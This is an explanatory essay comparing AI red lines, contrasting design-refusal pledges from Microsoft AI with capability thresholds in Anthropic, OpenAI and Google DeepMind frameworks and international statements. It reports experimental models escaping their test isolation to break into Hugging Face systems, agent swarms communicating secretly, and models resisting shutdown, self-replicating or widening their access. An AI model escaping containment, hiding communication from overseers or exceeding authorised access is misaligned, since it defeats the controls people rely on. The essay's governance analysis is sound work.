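# Promises never to build and capability thresholds: two forms of AI red line compared

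## What a red line has to state

An AI red line is a limit that a developer says it will not cross, or will not cross until it has met stated conditions. Companies that build advanced AI models publish these limits mostly voluntarily and word them in two quite different ways.

Some developers make a design-refusal pledge, a promise never to build, or never to aim at building, a system with a named property. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Microsoft AI's head, Mustafa Suleyman, wrote that the company was working towards systems far beyond human ability, but not towards "an unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy". Other developers set a capability threshold, a level of model ability at which they must act. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), if a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical computer systems without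 human help, the company must halt further development until it has specified good enough safeguards.

The two forms of red line can be compared on how well they are defined, whether anyone can enforce them, and how hard they are to evade. The comparison has to start with their wording, because short pledges leave a lot out.

### The parts of a commitment

The most developed template is the if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky (2024) describes it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. If a model has capability X, the developer must have risk mitigations Y in place, and it will delay release or further development if it needs time to do so. The idea goes back to work he did in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) gave five headings for a good policy: limits, protections, evaluation,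 response and accountability.

METR had thresholds in mind. To cover promises never to build as well, it helps to split accountability into its pieces and to add a line for exceptions. A commitment of either form then has seven parts to fix:

1. Whom it binds. A company's name settles less than one might think, since subsidiaries, business partners and customers who modify a model may all fall outside it.
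2. What it forbids or measures.
3. What triggers the duty. This could be a test result, an accident or an outside body's finding. Karnofsky suggests a buffer, so that the duty begins when tests show a dangerous ability to be near and not only once it has clearly arrived.
4. What the developer must then do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists halting deployment and halting development as separate items, and a company can do the first while it goes on training.
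5. What exceptions it allows. Karnofsky describes "escape clauses" that release a developer if a rival outside the commitments is close to building a more capable model.
6. Who judges whether the trigger has occurred and whether the response is good enough.
7. Who may amend it, and when. METR (2024) warned that a developer who rewrites its evaluations after a model crosses a threshold may undermine the accountability that the commitment was meant to create, since it will be under pressure to design new tests that give the answer it wants.

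An invented company, Alder, promises, "We will never build an AI system that sets its own goals." Another invented company, Birch, promises, "If testing shows that our model can help a novice make a biological weapon, we will not release it until we have adequate safeguards."

| Part | Alder (design refusal) | Birch (capability threshold) |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | The company; partners and customers unclear | The same |
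| What it forbids or measures | A property, with no test for it | An ability, with no pass mark |
| Trigger | None, since the duty always applies | A test result; no schedule for testing |
| What the developer must do | Refrain from building; blank if such a system turns up anyway | Withhold release; blank on training and on use inside the company |
| Exceptions | None | None stated |
| Who judges | Blank | Blank |
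| Who may amend it | Blank | Blank |

Alder's pledge sounds like the stricter of the two, and it is stricter about exceptions. Its problem is in the second row. Suppose a customer tells Alder's system to raise a shop's sales, and the system decides on its own to pursue a new kind of buyer. Alder's engineers could argue in good faith either that the system set its own goal or that it only found a step towards the customer's. They would also have no instructions if they trained an ordinary model and later discovered that it had the forbidden property.

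Birch's engineers know roughly what to test for, but much of the vagueness is now in the words "help", "novice" and "adequate". Karnofsky's own example shows how much detail it takes to make such terms specific enough to dispute. His novice has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep relevant expertise. The model crosses the line if its advice would give such a person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon, where "substantial" might mean more than 10 percent.

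Both companies leave the last two rows blank. This is unsurprising, because naming an outside judge or giving up the right to amend would limit their discretion.

### Limits on building, on ability and on use

Alder restricts what it builds, while Birch sets conditions that depend on what a model can do. A third kind of limit covers what people do with a model. People often confuse the three in public arguments about red lines.

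The most familiar red lines are limits on use. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a petition to governments from the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, gives the example of a ban on handing nuclear launch authority to AI. Its organisers also point to Anthropic, which in early 2026 refused to drop restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. A limit like that restrains the customer, so it can hold even if the model is capable of the forbidden work.

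A developer can cross a limit on ability without intending to, just by training a better general-purpose model, so models need regular testing against it. A limit on building concerns design choices, such as whether engineers give a system a standing objective or leave people a way to switch it off. Those choices may be easier to see from inside a company than from outside.

The World Economic Forum (2025) and the *Global Call* both use a simpler division, between harmful uses by humans and harmful behaviour by AI systems. "Behaviour" is too broad for comparing pledges. The *Global Call* uses it to cover both a ban on developing systems that people cannot immediately shut down, which limits what may be built, and a ban on deploying systems that facilitate weapons of mass destruction, which depends on what a system can do. Ability also differs from conduct, since a model may be able to break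 into computers and never do so, and a record of good conduct would not reveal the ability.

### The terms that recur

A capability evaluation is a test meant to show what a model can do, including under strong prompting and with tools. Karnofsky ranks the options for a case like Birch's from most informative to most practical. The ideal experiment, which nobody could responsibly run, would give novices basic equipment and the model, tell them to make and release a weapon, and compare their success with that of a group without the model. A laboratory could instead set tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen. A more practical option is to have a human expert play the part of a future model in a chat with novices. The transcripts would show which steps are hardest and supply questions for automated tests. The most practical approach, and the most common when Karnofsky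 wrote, is a set of biology or chemistry questions easier than the real task.

An easy test is more informative when a model fails it than when it passes. A model that fails is probably no substitute for an expert adviser, but one that passes may have memorised the answers or may still be useless in a laboratory. Failure is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get the model to succeed, because better prompts, further training or extra tools might bring out an ability they missed. Karnofsky concedes that it will probably never be possible to rule out a dangerous capability completely.

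A safeguard is a measure that lowers the risk from a capable model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests or monitoring what users ask. Neither is much use unless the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, are secure, because anyone who holds the weights can undo the refusal training. Karnofsky's example therefore requires both that a determined user reliably fail to get the advice out of the model and that a terrorist group be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy or even store the model.

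Autonomy, one of the properties that developers promise to avoid or watch for, is the degree to which a system chooses goals or acts without human direction or approval. An agent that runs a project alone for a week has much more autonomy than a coding assistant that asks before each change. A promise to avoid "high degrees of autonomy" therefore needs a cut-off point before anyone can check it.

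Self-replication means that a system copies itself to computers its operators did not assign to it, and runs there. It does not include a company installing its model on more of its own servers. OpenAI groups this ability with the abilities to survive, resist shutdown and acquire resources. That seems sensible, because a copied file does little harm without a machine to run on.

Recursive self-improvement is a repeating loop in which AI systems improve the AI systems that succeed them. People disagree about how much human involvement the term allows, and the wording can decide whether a developer has crossed a red line. OpenAI's framework equates it with fully automated AI research and development, and accepts either of two signs: an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists, or a speed-up, sustained for several months, in which a generation of model improvement takes a fifth of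 the time it took in 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules out systems able to improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". On a literal reading, a laboratory whose AI designs each new model at five times the 2024 pace, while engineers review, assist with and approve the work, could cross OpenAI's line but not the IDAIS one.

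### From Beijing and Seoul to the United Nations

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) is a series of meetings of leading AI scientists and governance experts from China and elsewhere. The statement came out of its Beijing meeting of 10–11 March 2024. The newsletter AI Safety in China counted 24 signatories, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. The signatories named five red lines: autonomous replication or improvement, power seeking, assisting weapon development, cyberattacks and deception.

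Most of the Beijing lines concern what an AI system is able to do, although they look like absolute prohibitions. For example, no AI system "should be able to" carry out cyberattacks that cause serious losses. The line on power seeking instead concerns conduct, forbidding a system to take actions that unduly increase its influence. Each line is phrased as a limit on AI systems, which leaves open who must comply with it. The signatories partly addressed this in a roadmap that put the burden of proof on developers and proposed making access to global markets conditional on national rules passing an international audit.

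FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) reports that IDAIS took up enforcement again in Venice that September. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* then asked developers to show their national authorities that their systems would not cross red lines like those from Beijing. These are scientists' recommendations and have no legal force. Their main effect so far may have been to supply wording for later campaigns.

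Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, agreed to set thresholds in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, published on 21 May 2024. Microsoft also signed, so it had already accepted this form of red line before its AI division began refusing certain designs. Each signatory agreed to define the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. They also agreed that, "in the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

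That is a strong duty to act, and the text adds that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". The other parts are weaker. Each company writes its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate". It must explain how, "if at all", outsiders help judge its adherence. It may also change its approach if it publishes its reasons.

The UK government had added more organisations to the list by February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks of this kind before the French summit and still use them. Governments have moved more slowly. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed at Seoul to develop shared risk thresholds. More than two years later, nobody had specified such thresholds, and world leaders were still calling for an institution to deal with them.

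Karnofsky's paper appeared in September 2024, when three companies had relatively detailed policies. He argued that people who expect dangerous AI soon and people who expect it late or never could both accept an if-then commitment, because the second group would expect to do little beyond testing. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) followed, listing six candidate triggers. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure through her to both Anthropic and OpenAI. He did not expect voluntary commitments alone to keep risks low, and he thought them a poor fit for harms that build up through many small incidents. He imagined regulation based on tested commitments in as little as two years or so, which would be about now.

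The *Global Call*, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asked governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent figures have signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It defines red lines as bans on uses or behaviours too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances", but it does not endorse any particular line. Its organisers cite company threshold policies as red lines already in operation, although those policies mostly permit a dangerous capability once safeguards exist. The campaign has not chosen between a prohibition that holds in all circumstances and a condition that a company can satisfy.

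Its organisers' account of progress to mid-2026 mostly describes workshops and meetings with diplomats. They report that the same six areas of risk came up in every workshop, which suggests some agreement about what to worry about. But The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026), written after one of these gatherings, states that its specific red lines do not represent full consensus among participants.

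The leaders of Finland and Norway took up a related idea on 21 September 2026, when they launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Borrowing from the threshold form, they asked UN members to explore an institution able to "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) counted 22 endorsements, none from the United States, China, Britain or France, and noted that the statement is not binding and specifies no thresholds. The next day President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

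The *Global Call*'s deadline now looks out of reach. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that on 23 November 2026, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for AI risks with independent oversight.

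## What Microsoft AI says it will not build

A binding international limit is still far off, and the red lines now in force are mostly ones companies wrote for themselves. Microsoft AI, the division that trains Microsoft's own MAI models, is the main example of a developer that promises not to build certain kinds of AI. The promise appears in an essay, interviews, a social media post and a draft code of conduct, and its strength varies considerably between them.

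### From the essay to containment first

Suleyman wrote *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* in November 2025 to introduce a new research team. He defines superintelligence as AI that far exceeds human performance at all tasks. He expects such a system to have an open-ended ability to learn, so it would probably keep improving after it overtook people. Every laboratory, start-up and government would then have to work permanently to keep it safe. He writes that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he has met has a reassuring answer to how anyone could guarantee its safety.

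His alternative, humanist superintelligence, consists of systems that work on particular problems and "tend towards the domain specific". His main example is medicine. Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, reached 85 percent on the New England Journal of Medicine's case challenges, while human doctors reach about 20 percent at best. He argues that a series of such narrow systems "poses less severe alignment or containment challenges" than a single system built to outperform people at everything.

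Suleyman's plainest refusal, late in the essay, is that "we are not building a superintelligence at any cost, with no limits". This rules out less than it seems to, because a superintelligence with one limit would satisfy it. He also promises "real restrictions on autonomy" but does not specify a level. He does not confine Microsoft to narrow tools either, since one of his three applications is an AI companion for everyone that helps people learn, act and be productive. In a shorter statement on the same day, *MAI's Superintelligence Team is built to pursue a bold new vision* (2025), he described humanist superintelligence as AI "designed to remain controllable". This gives engineers an aim but, again, does not specify the point at which they would have failed.

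In a Bloomberg interview a month later, in December 2025, Suleyman went further and said that Microsoft would not continue to develop a system that could "run away from us". The essay contains no commitment to stop work already under way. Taken by itself, his statement has the form of an if-then commitment, but the condition is undefined. It does not specify what evidence would show that a system could run away, who would judge that evidence, or whether Microsoft would stop the whole project or only change the part that caused alarm.

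NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO* (2026) reports that Suleyman described his stance in that interview as "novel" for the industry. The article also says the November essay calls containment and alignment "red lines", but that phrase does not appear in the essay. According to the same article, Suleyman used the term "the anti-goal" on a podcast for a superintelligence able to improve itself, set its own objectives and operate independently of human control. Those are close to the properties people have in mind when they say Microsoft refuses to build certain systems. Calling such a system an anti-goal means the company is trying to avoid it, which is weaker than promising never to build it.

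His argument depends largely on the distinction between containment and alignment. In the essay, to contain a system is to "secure and control" it, while to align it is to make it care enough about humans not to harm them. In a post on X on 7 January 2026, he described containment as being able to set boundaries on a system, restrict its agency and enforce the constraints, and alignment as getting the system to reflect human values and act in humanity's interests. He considers alignment without enforceable limits little more than "asking nicely". He thinks the industry has worked on the two in the wrong order, because "You can't steer something you can't control".

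A company that gives an AI assistant access to its email could train the assistant not to send confidential files to outsiders, which is alignment. It could also give the assistant an account that cannot send mail outside the company, which is containment. If the training fails in a way nobody notices, the restricted account still protects the files.

This is a good reason to want containment, but I-would-rather-have-a-fence arguments depend on the fence holding.

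In July 2026, during a security evaluation, experimental OpenAI models bypassed the restrictions meant to isolate them and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. TechRadar's *An unreleased AI tackled a 150-year-old math problem* concludes that no proof can guarantee that a sufficiently resourceful system will respect every restriction. The more capable the system, the more its developers may end up relying on its goals. Suleyman seems less attached to the order than he was in January. TechRadar quotes him calling safety and alignment "the only thing that matters", though one remark is weak evidence of a change of mind.

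### What is in the draft Code

Microsoft AI released its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026) as a draft on 14 September 2026. It is 37 pages long, according to InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026). In a Reuters interview carried by The Indian Express, Suleyman presented the Code as a constitution of sorts for Microsoft's future models. He also called the Hugging Face attack "a warning shot", though work on the Code had begun some months before the attack.

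Two sets of rules in the Code take priority over everything else. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) gives the fullest account of them. The Absolute Constraints forbid a model to help with:

- explosives, and weapons that use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials
- building or altering any other sort of weapon
- cyberattacks
- manipulating large numbers of people in harmful ways
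- the sexual abuse or exploitation of children, including images of it
- deepfakes meant to do harm
- spying on civilians, where it is illegal or done en masse
- violent acts, terrorism or persecution

These are limits on use, which Microsoft hopes to enforce through the model's refusals. They allow authorised defensive work, so a model may write a test exploit for a bank that is checking its own systems.

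The Human Control Requirements are closer to what most people mean by keeping AI under control. A model must respect attempts to interrupt it, correct it or shut it down. It must stay within the scope people have authorised and must not set its own goals. It also must not widen its access, get round restrictions in its environment, hide traces of its actions from human auditors, or keep working on its own after its authorisation expires.

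Suppose a hospital asks a model to reconcile its drug stock and permits it to work until six in the morning. The model finds that the records for one storeroom need an administrator's login, and that the password is in a shared file. Using the password would widen the model's access, so it must leave that storeroom out. It must stop at six even if it hasn't finished, and it may not remove the record of what it tried.

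The right result under the Code is therefore an incomplete stocktake. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reports that a model should fail a task if completing it would break a rule. This is perhaps the most useful rule in the document, because it specifies what a model should do when two instructions conflict. Developers commonly reward models for finishing tasks, and a model that has learned to finish no matter what may treat a restriction as an obstacle.

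Microsoft ranks instructions in a fixed order, with the Code first, then the policies of the operator (the business that deploys the model), then the user's wishes. The hospital could tell the model to discuss only stock, and a pharmacist could ask for shorter answers, but neither could authorise the model to resist shutdown.

InfoCom reports that Microsoft also promises not to let its models communicate in ways that people cannot plainly understand, either in their chain of thought (the working text a model writes before it answers) or in exchanges with other AI systems. This is meant to let researchers and automated monitors follow what a model is doing. The exchanges between systems may matter more than the chain of thought. *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026), a Fortune interview with Suleyman, mentions recent incidents in which swarms of agents communicated secretly on message boards.

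By Suleyman's January definitions, much of this is alignment. Training a model to accept shutdown is alignment, whereas a power switch that the model cannot reach is containment. The principle of minimum privilege is also alignment, because it relies on a model with access to many tools to use only the access its task requires. An operator who never granted the extra access would be containing the model. The rules that attracted most attention in September work only if a model has learned to follow them, but Microsoft's plans still include containment, since it also plans guardrails and monitoring and intends the Code to work alongside its other safety processes.

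InfoCom reports that Microsoft also rejects a race towards a general-purpose superintelligence that could get round these protections, and accepts that this may mean giving up some generality, autonomy or capability. Few companies say publicly that they are willing to sell a less capable product, so the statement deserves some weight. It would deserve more if Microsoft had said how much it would give up, or under what circumstances.

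### Not yet in force

Microsoft has not trained any current MAI model on the Code. It opened a six-week public consultation in September, promised a revised version by the end of 2026, and intends that version to guide the development of its models from 2027. TechRadar's later article still refers to the September draft. Infobae's *Microsoft comparte el Código de Conducta que guiará el desarrollo* (2026) counts seven MAI models released before the Code, for uses including speech, images, programming and security.

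Microsoft is also preparing tests called Humanist AI Evaluations. InfoCom describes an initial method covering 15 basic behaviours, from transparency to support for human autonomy, each divided into smaller features that the company can grade. One scenario checks whether a model that has to stop a file transfer does so without undoing the completed steps on its own initiative. This is a sensible check, since undoing them would be another unauthorised action. The published examples are synthetic conversations that Microsoft generated with one of its own models, MAI-Thinking-1. A well-behaved answer in a conversation is only weak evidence of how a model would act with real access to files.

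Help Net Security's list of the Human Control Requirements includes neither self-improvement nor self-replication. A model that copied itself to an outside server would presumably break the listed rules against widening its access and leaving its authorised scope, but a model that helped design its successor at its engineers' request would break none of the rules. The November essay discusses self-improvement only as the reason containment would have to last for ever, and it does not mention self-replication.

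### Refusals, promises to stop and targets

Microsoft makes three kinds of statement. Some are refusals to design, in which the company says it will not build, or aim to build, a certain kind of system. Others are promises to stop work if a danger appears. The rest are behaviour targets, which describe how a finished model should act.

| Statement | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not building a superintelligence "at any cost, with no limits" (essay) | Refusal to design | Names a system that Microsoft is not building |
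| A self-improving, goal-setting, independent system is "the anti-goal" (podcast) | Refusal to design, in a weak form | States an aim and promises nothing |
| Will not continue developing a system that could "run away from us" (Bloomberg) | Promise to stop | Applies after work has begun |
| Containment must come before alignment (January post) | None of the three | An argument about priorities |
| No race to a general superintelligence that could get round protections (Code) | Refusal to design | Rules out a direction of development |
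| No AI designed to be a person or to imitate consciousness (Code) | Refusal to design | Addresses the designers directly |
| No communication beyond plain human understanding (Code) | Mainly a behaviour target | Would also restrict design if Microsoft gave up training methods that make reasoning illegible |
| Accept shutdown, set no goals, stay within scope (Code) | Behaviour target | Describes what a model does |
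| Refuse help with weapons, cyberattacks and other serious harms (Code) | Behaviour target | Describes what a model does |
| Fail a task rather than break a rule (Code) | Behaviour target | Describes what a model does |

Strictly, a pledge is a design refusal only if the developer refuses to design the system at all. A promise to stop lets the developer build the system until something goes wrong or looks likely to. A behaviour target lets the developer build a system that is fully able to do the forbidden thing, provided that it has learned not to. For example, a model that could easily defeat any attempt to switch it off, but always complied when asked, would meet Microsoft's Human Control Requirements, even though building it would break a promise never to build a system capable of escaping control.

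On this reading, little of Microsoft's text is design refusal. The essay has only a few loosely worded sentences of it. In the Code, all eight kinds of forbidden help and all the Human Control Requirements are behaviour targets, as one would expect in a manual for training models. The clear exceptions are the rejection of an unconstrained general superintelligence and the rule about consciousness. So the popular summary, that Microsoft has promised never to build AI that sets its own goals, treats a rule about how models should behave as a rule about what engineers may build.

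### The strictest sentence

The rule about consciousness is the strictest of the refusals and the only one that reads like an instruction to an engineer. As Infobae quotes it in Spanish, humanist AI is not conscious and must not be designed to imitate consciousness. Microsoft connects this rule to the risk of losing control. ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (2026) quotes the company's view that training systems to imitate consciousness-like states "increases the challenge of containment, control, and alignment". In the same passage, Microsoft concedes that the science of AI consciousness is far from settled. Its flat statement that its models are not conscious therefore looks overconfident, especially next to Anthropic, which says it is "deeply uncertain" whether its model Claude can develop sentience or moral status. The refusal does not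 depend on which company is right, because a company can decline to build an imitation of consciousness without knowing whether the real thing is possible.

The sentence does better than the invented company Alder's pledge on the seven parts of a commitment, though it has some of the same gaps. It binds Microsoft AI only for its own models, so it does not cover a model that Microsoft sells but did not train. It clearly forbids a designer from scripting a chatbot to plead for its life. It is much less clear whether it forbids a model from saying "I'm worried" when the model picked up the phrase from human writing and nobody trained it out. Microsoft AI advertises its MAI-Voice-2 model as producing "expressive" speech, and people could reasonably disagree about how expressive a voice can be before it suggests an inner life.

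The duty has no trigger because it would apply at all times once the Code took effect. It requires Microsoft only to refrain, and the sentence does not cover what to do if a model turns out to imitate consciousness although nobody designed it to. The sentence also contains no exceptions. Elsewhere Microsoft acknowledges that some authorised organisations, in fields such as national security and defensive cybersecurity, may need capabilities that ordinary configuration does not provide, but it is hard to see why any of them would need an AI that pretends to feel. The sentence names no one to judge compliance. Microsoft is writing the evaluations and will decide which consultation comments to adopt, so it keeps the power to amend the Code.

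The refusal that matters more for loss of control does worse on the same list. "At any cost, with no limits" forbids so little that there is hardly any need to ask who judges whether Microsoft has kept to it. A stricter version would have to name a property that an engineer could recognise in a design document, such as a standing objective that no user set, or an agent that can extend its own permissions. Microsoft's Human Control Requirements already contain most of the vocabulary for this, but they are rules for how its models behave. Microsoft would have to add matching rules for what its staff must not build.

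### The case for refusing to design

These sentences are loosely worded, but the case for promising never to build something is stronger than Microsoft's use of it. Suleyman's argument starts from his claim that nobody knows how to guarantee control of a system that keeps getting smarter. If he is right, a company that promises to have adequate safeguards ready when such a system arrives is promising to solve an unsolved problem in time. A promise never to build the system applies before the danger exists and doesn't depend on a solution being found. Suleyman wants humanist superintelligence to serve people "regardless of the status of frontier safety and alignment research", and he insists that avoiding harm must come before acceleration.

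The argument depends on narrow systems delivering most of the benefits of general ones. If they can, as Suleyman hopes, society loses little by refusing to build the general kind. His medical example is encouraging, but diagnosis from a written case is a task with a known answer, and it does not show that narrow systems could replace general ones in research or office work. He also admits that less safe forms of superintelligence might develop faster and operate more freely. A company that refuses alone could lose ground to one that does not, and the dangerous system would exist anyway. Suleyman's answer is coordination, which he told Herrera should include telling "responsible third parties" how capable models are. He is therefore asking for capabilities to be measured, although his laboratory is better known for refusing to build certain systems.

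Another advantage of refusal is that it needs no test. A developer working with thresholds always runs some risk that its tests have missed a dangerous ability, but engineers who decide not to give an agent a standing objective know that they haven't given it one. This advantage applies only to properties that somebody has to put there, not to those that arise in training without being designed. Microsoft seems to accept that refusal is not enough, since it is developing evaluations for the Code, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) separately tracks advanced autonomy and loss of control.

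Suleyman opens his essay by asking "what kind of AI does the world really want?", and a refusal to build something is an answer that people outside the field can assess. Almost anyone can have a view on whether a company should build a machine that nobody can switch off, but very few can say whether a given score on a biology test should delay a release. Microsoft held focus groups with members of the public while drafting the Code, and it would have been hard to hold a useful one on the pass mark for a capability evaluation.

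Wording that is easy to agree with can also hide disagreement, because two people may both approve of AI that serves "human flourishing" and want quite different things from it. Microsoft asks in its consultation, ITPro reports, how to be more concrete about that phrase and "Where is the language too loose to evaluate?" The sentences about superintelligence would be good ones to examine first.

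## How a capability threshold works

Unlike a promise never to build something, which can fit in one sentence, a capability threshold needs a procedure. It has no effect until someone has tested a model, interpreted the results and decided what to do. The procedure is broadly the same at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Staff describe how a model could contribute to a catastrophe, set the level of ability at which that becomes plausible, test the model, decide whether it has reached that level, and install safeguards. Then someone decides whether the company may continue training the model or release it.

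### From threat model to release

A threat model is an account of who might cause a catastrophe with a model's help and what currently stops them. In one threat model from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a team wants to make a new chemical or biological weapon. The team has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, but it lacks one of the few hundred people in the world who could do the hardest design work. A model that could stand in for such a person would remove that obstacle.

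Company staff write the threat models, and their most dangerous mistake is probably leaving one out. Until July 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which was the use of frontier models inside the company and its frontier reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the monitoring did not cover every training run or test in which a model could use tools. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July did so during a test.

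The threshold expresses the threat model as a level of ability. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, propose changes to the thresholds. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in choosing directors. If they set the level too high, models become dangerous before reaching it, and if they set it too low, the company spends effort on models that don't need it. In 2024, Anthropic decided that it had set its threshold for self-replication too low. It concluded that models at that early level of ability did not need the stronger safeguards the threshold called for, and turned the threshold into a checkpoint for further testing.

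Testing is mostly the developer's job too, although outside groups run some of the evaluations. The main danger is that a weak test makes a model look safer than it is. Anthropic (2026) lists on its policy web page the shortcomings it found in the policy's first year. Some evaluations left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in steps before it answers, or taking the best of several attempts. One round finished three days late. Anthropic thought the resulting risk was minimal, which may well be right for the models of 2024. By February 2026 it had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but it wrote that ruling this out required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

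So test results often don't settle the matter, and people have to decide. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and what follows from it. They base it on a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks its argument about misaligned models into eight claims and includes Claude's review of the assessment. The board and the Trust normally hear about the decision afterwards. They have to approve it in advance only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' systems pose much of the risk anyway.

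At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group drawn from the company's own leaders recommends safeguards, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board has oversight. The weakness of both arrangements is that most of the people involved also have to worry about the release date. The expert staff beneath them matter too. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its catastrophic risk team in July 2026, a few weeks before the company faced its most serious threshold decision so far (cited in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

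Once a model has crossed a threshold, or might have, the company needs safeguards that match the threat. For a model that could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, Anthropic uses a package called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It includes classifiers (separate models that screen for dangerous requests and answers), rewards for outsiders who find ways round them, and tighter security for the model's weights. It is hard to decide how much protection is enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of OpenAI's 2025 text, calls the proposed safeguards against misuse reasonable in direction but says it is unclear "what level of assurance would suffice".

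The final decisions are whether to continue training the model and whether to release it, and OpenAI's framework treats them separately. OpenAI may not release a model at the High level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, while a model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds a safety review before a model moves from a sealed research environment to employees, and another before it moves to the public. Reviewing models before internal use is worthwhile because a company that checks only before release can find, as OpenAI did in July, that a model has already done damage from inside the laboratory.

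Companies can also hold a model back when no threshold obliges them to. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first phase of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted to improve alignment and the security of the weights before starting, according to his essay as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). In the same essay, Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

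### Self-improvement and autonomy in four frameworks

The frameworks are easiest to compare on AI that does AI research, because each has some version of that threshold.

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since July 2026, the threshold can be reached in two ways. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that AI progress runs at double its normal rate, probably because AI is doing the research. Progress has doubled if one year brings the gains of two normal years. Suppose that in a normal year a company trains with three times as much computing power and its algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Two normal years would give 9 × 9 = 81, so doubled progress would mean an 81-fold gain in one year. This is a much harder test than doubling each researcher's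 output, since twice the effort may not produce twice the progress.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. In August 2026 the company said it would "evolve" the framework to reflect more capable models and the environments they work in, but it had apparently not published a new version by the end of November. *Managing frontier AI risk* describes changes in practice but does not change the thresholds.

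Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In September 2025, it made their definitions more precise, to identify the threats that need the strictest governance (Google DeepMind, 2025). Version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from April 2026, added another kind of threshold, Tracked Capability Levels, in some domains.

| Framework | Threshold for self-improvement or autonomy | What it triggers |
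|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Models could "fully substitute" for all research staff, at up to five times the cost; or the company observes or expects "double the rate of progress", plausibly because of automation and likely to accelerate further | Ambitious security research, logging and AI analysis of all critical development work, systematic alignment tests, stronger attacks on its own safeguards, and published reports with outside review. A delay only in certain competitive situations |
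| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: as useful as giving every researcher a good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Critical: fully automated AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by a sustained fivefold speed-up on 2024 | High: no release until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. Critical: safeguards during development too, and a halt until the company has specified them |
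| Google DeepMind, levels as of September 2025 | AI has substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates; or a model can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Tighter security, and a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) before release or large-scale internal use |
| Microsoft, as first published in February 2025 | "Advanced autonomy", rated from low to critical | At high or critical, further review and safeguards before release; a pause if Microsoft cannot sufficiently reduce a risk |

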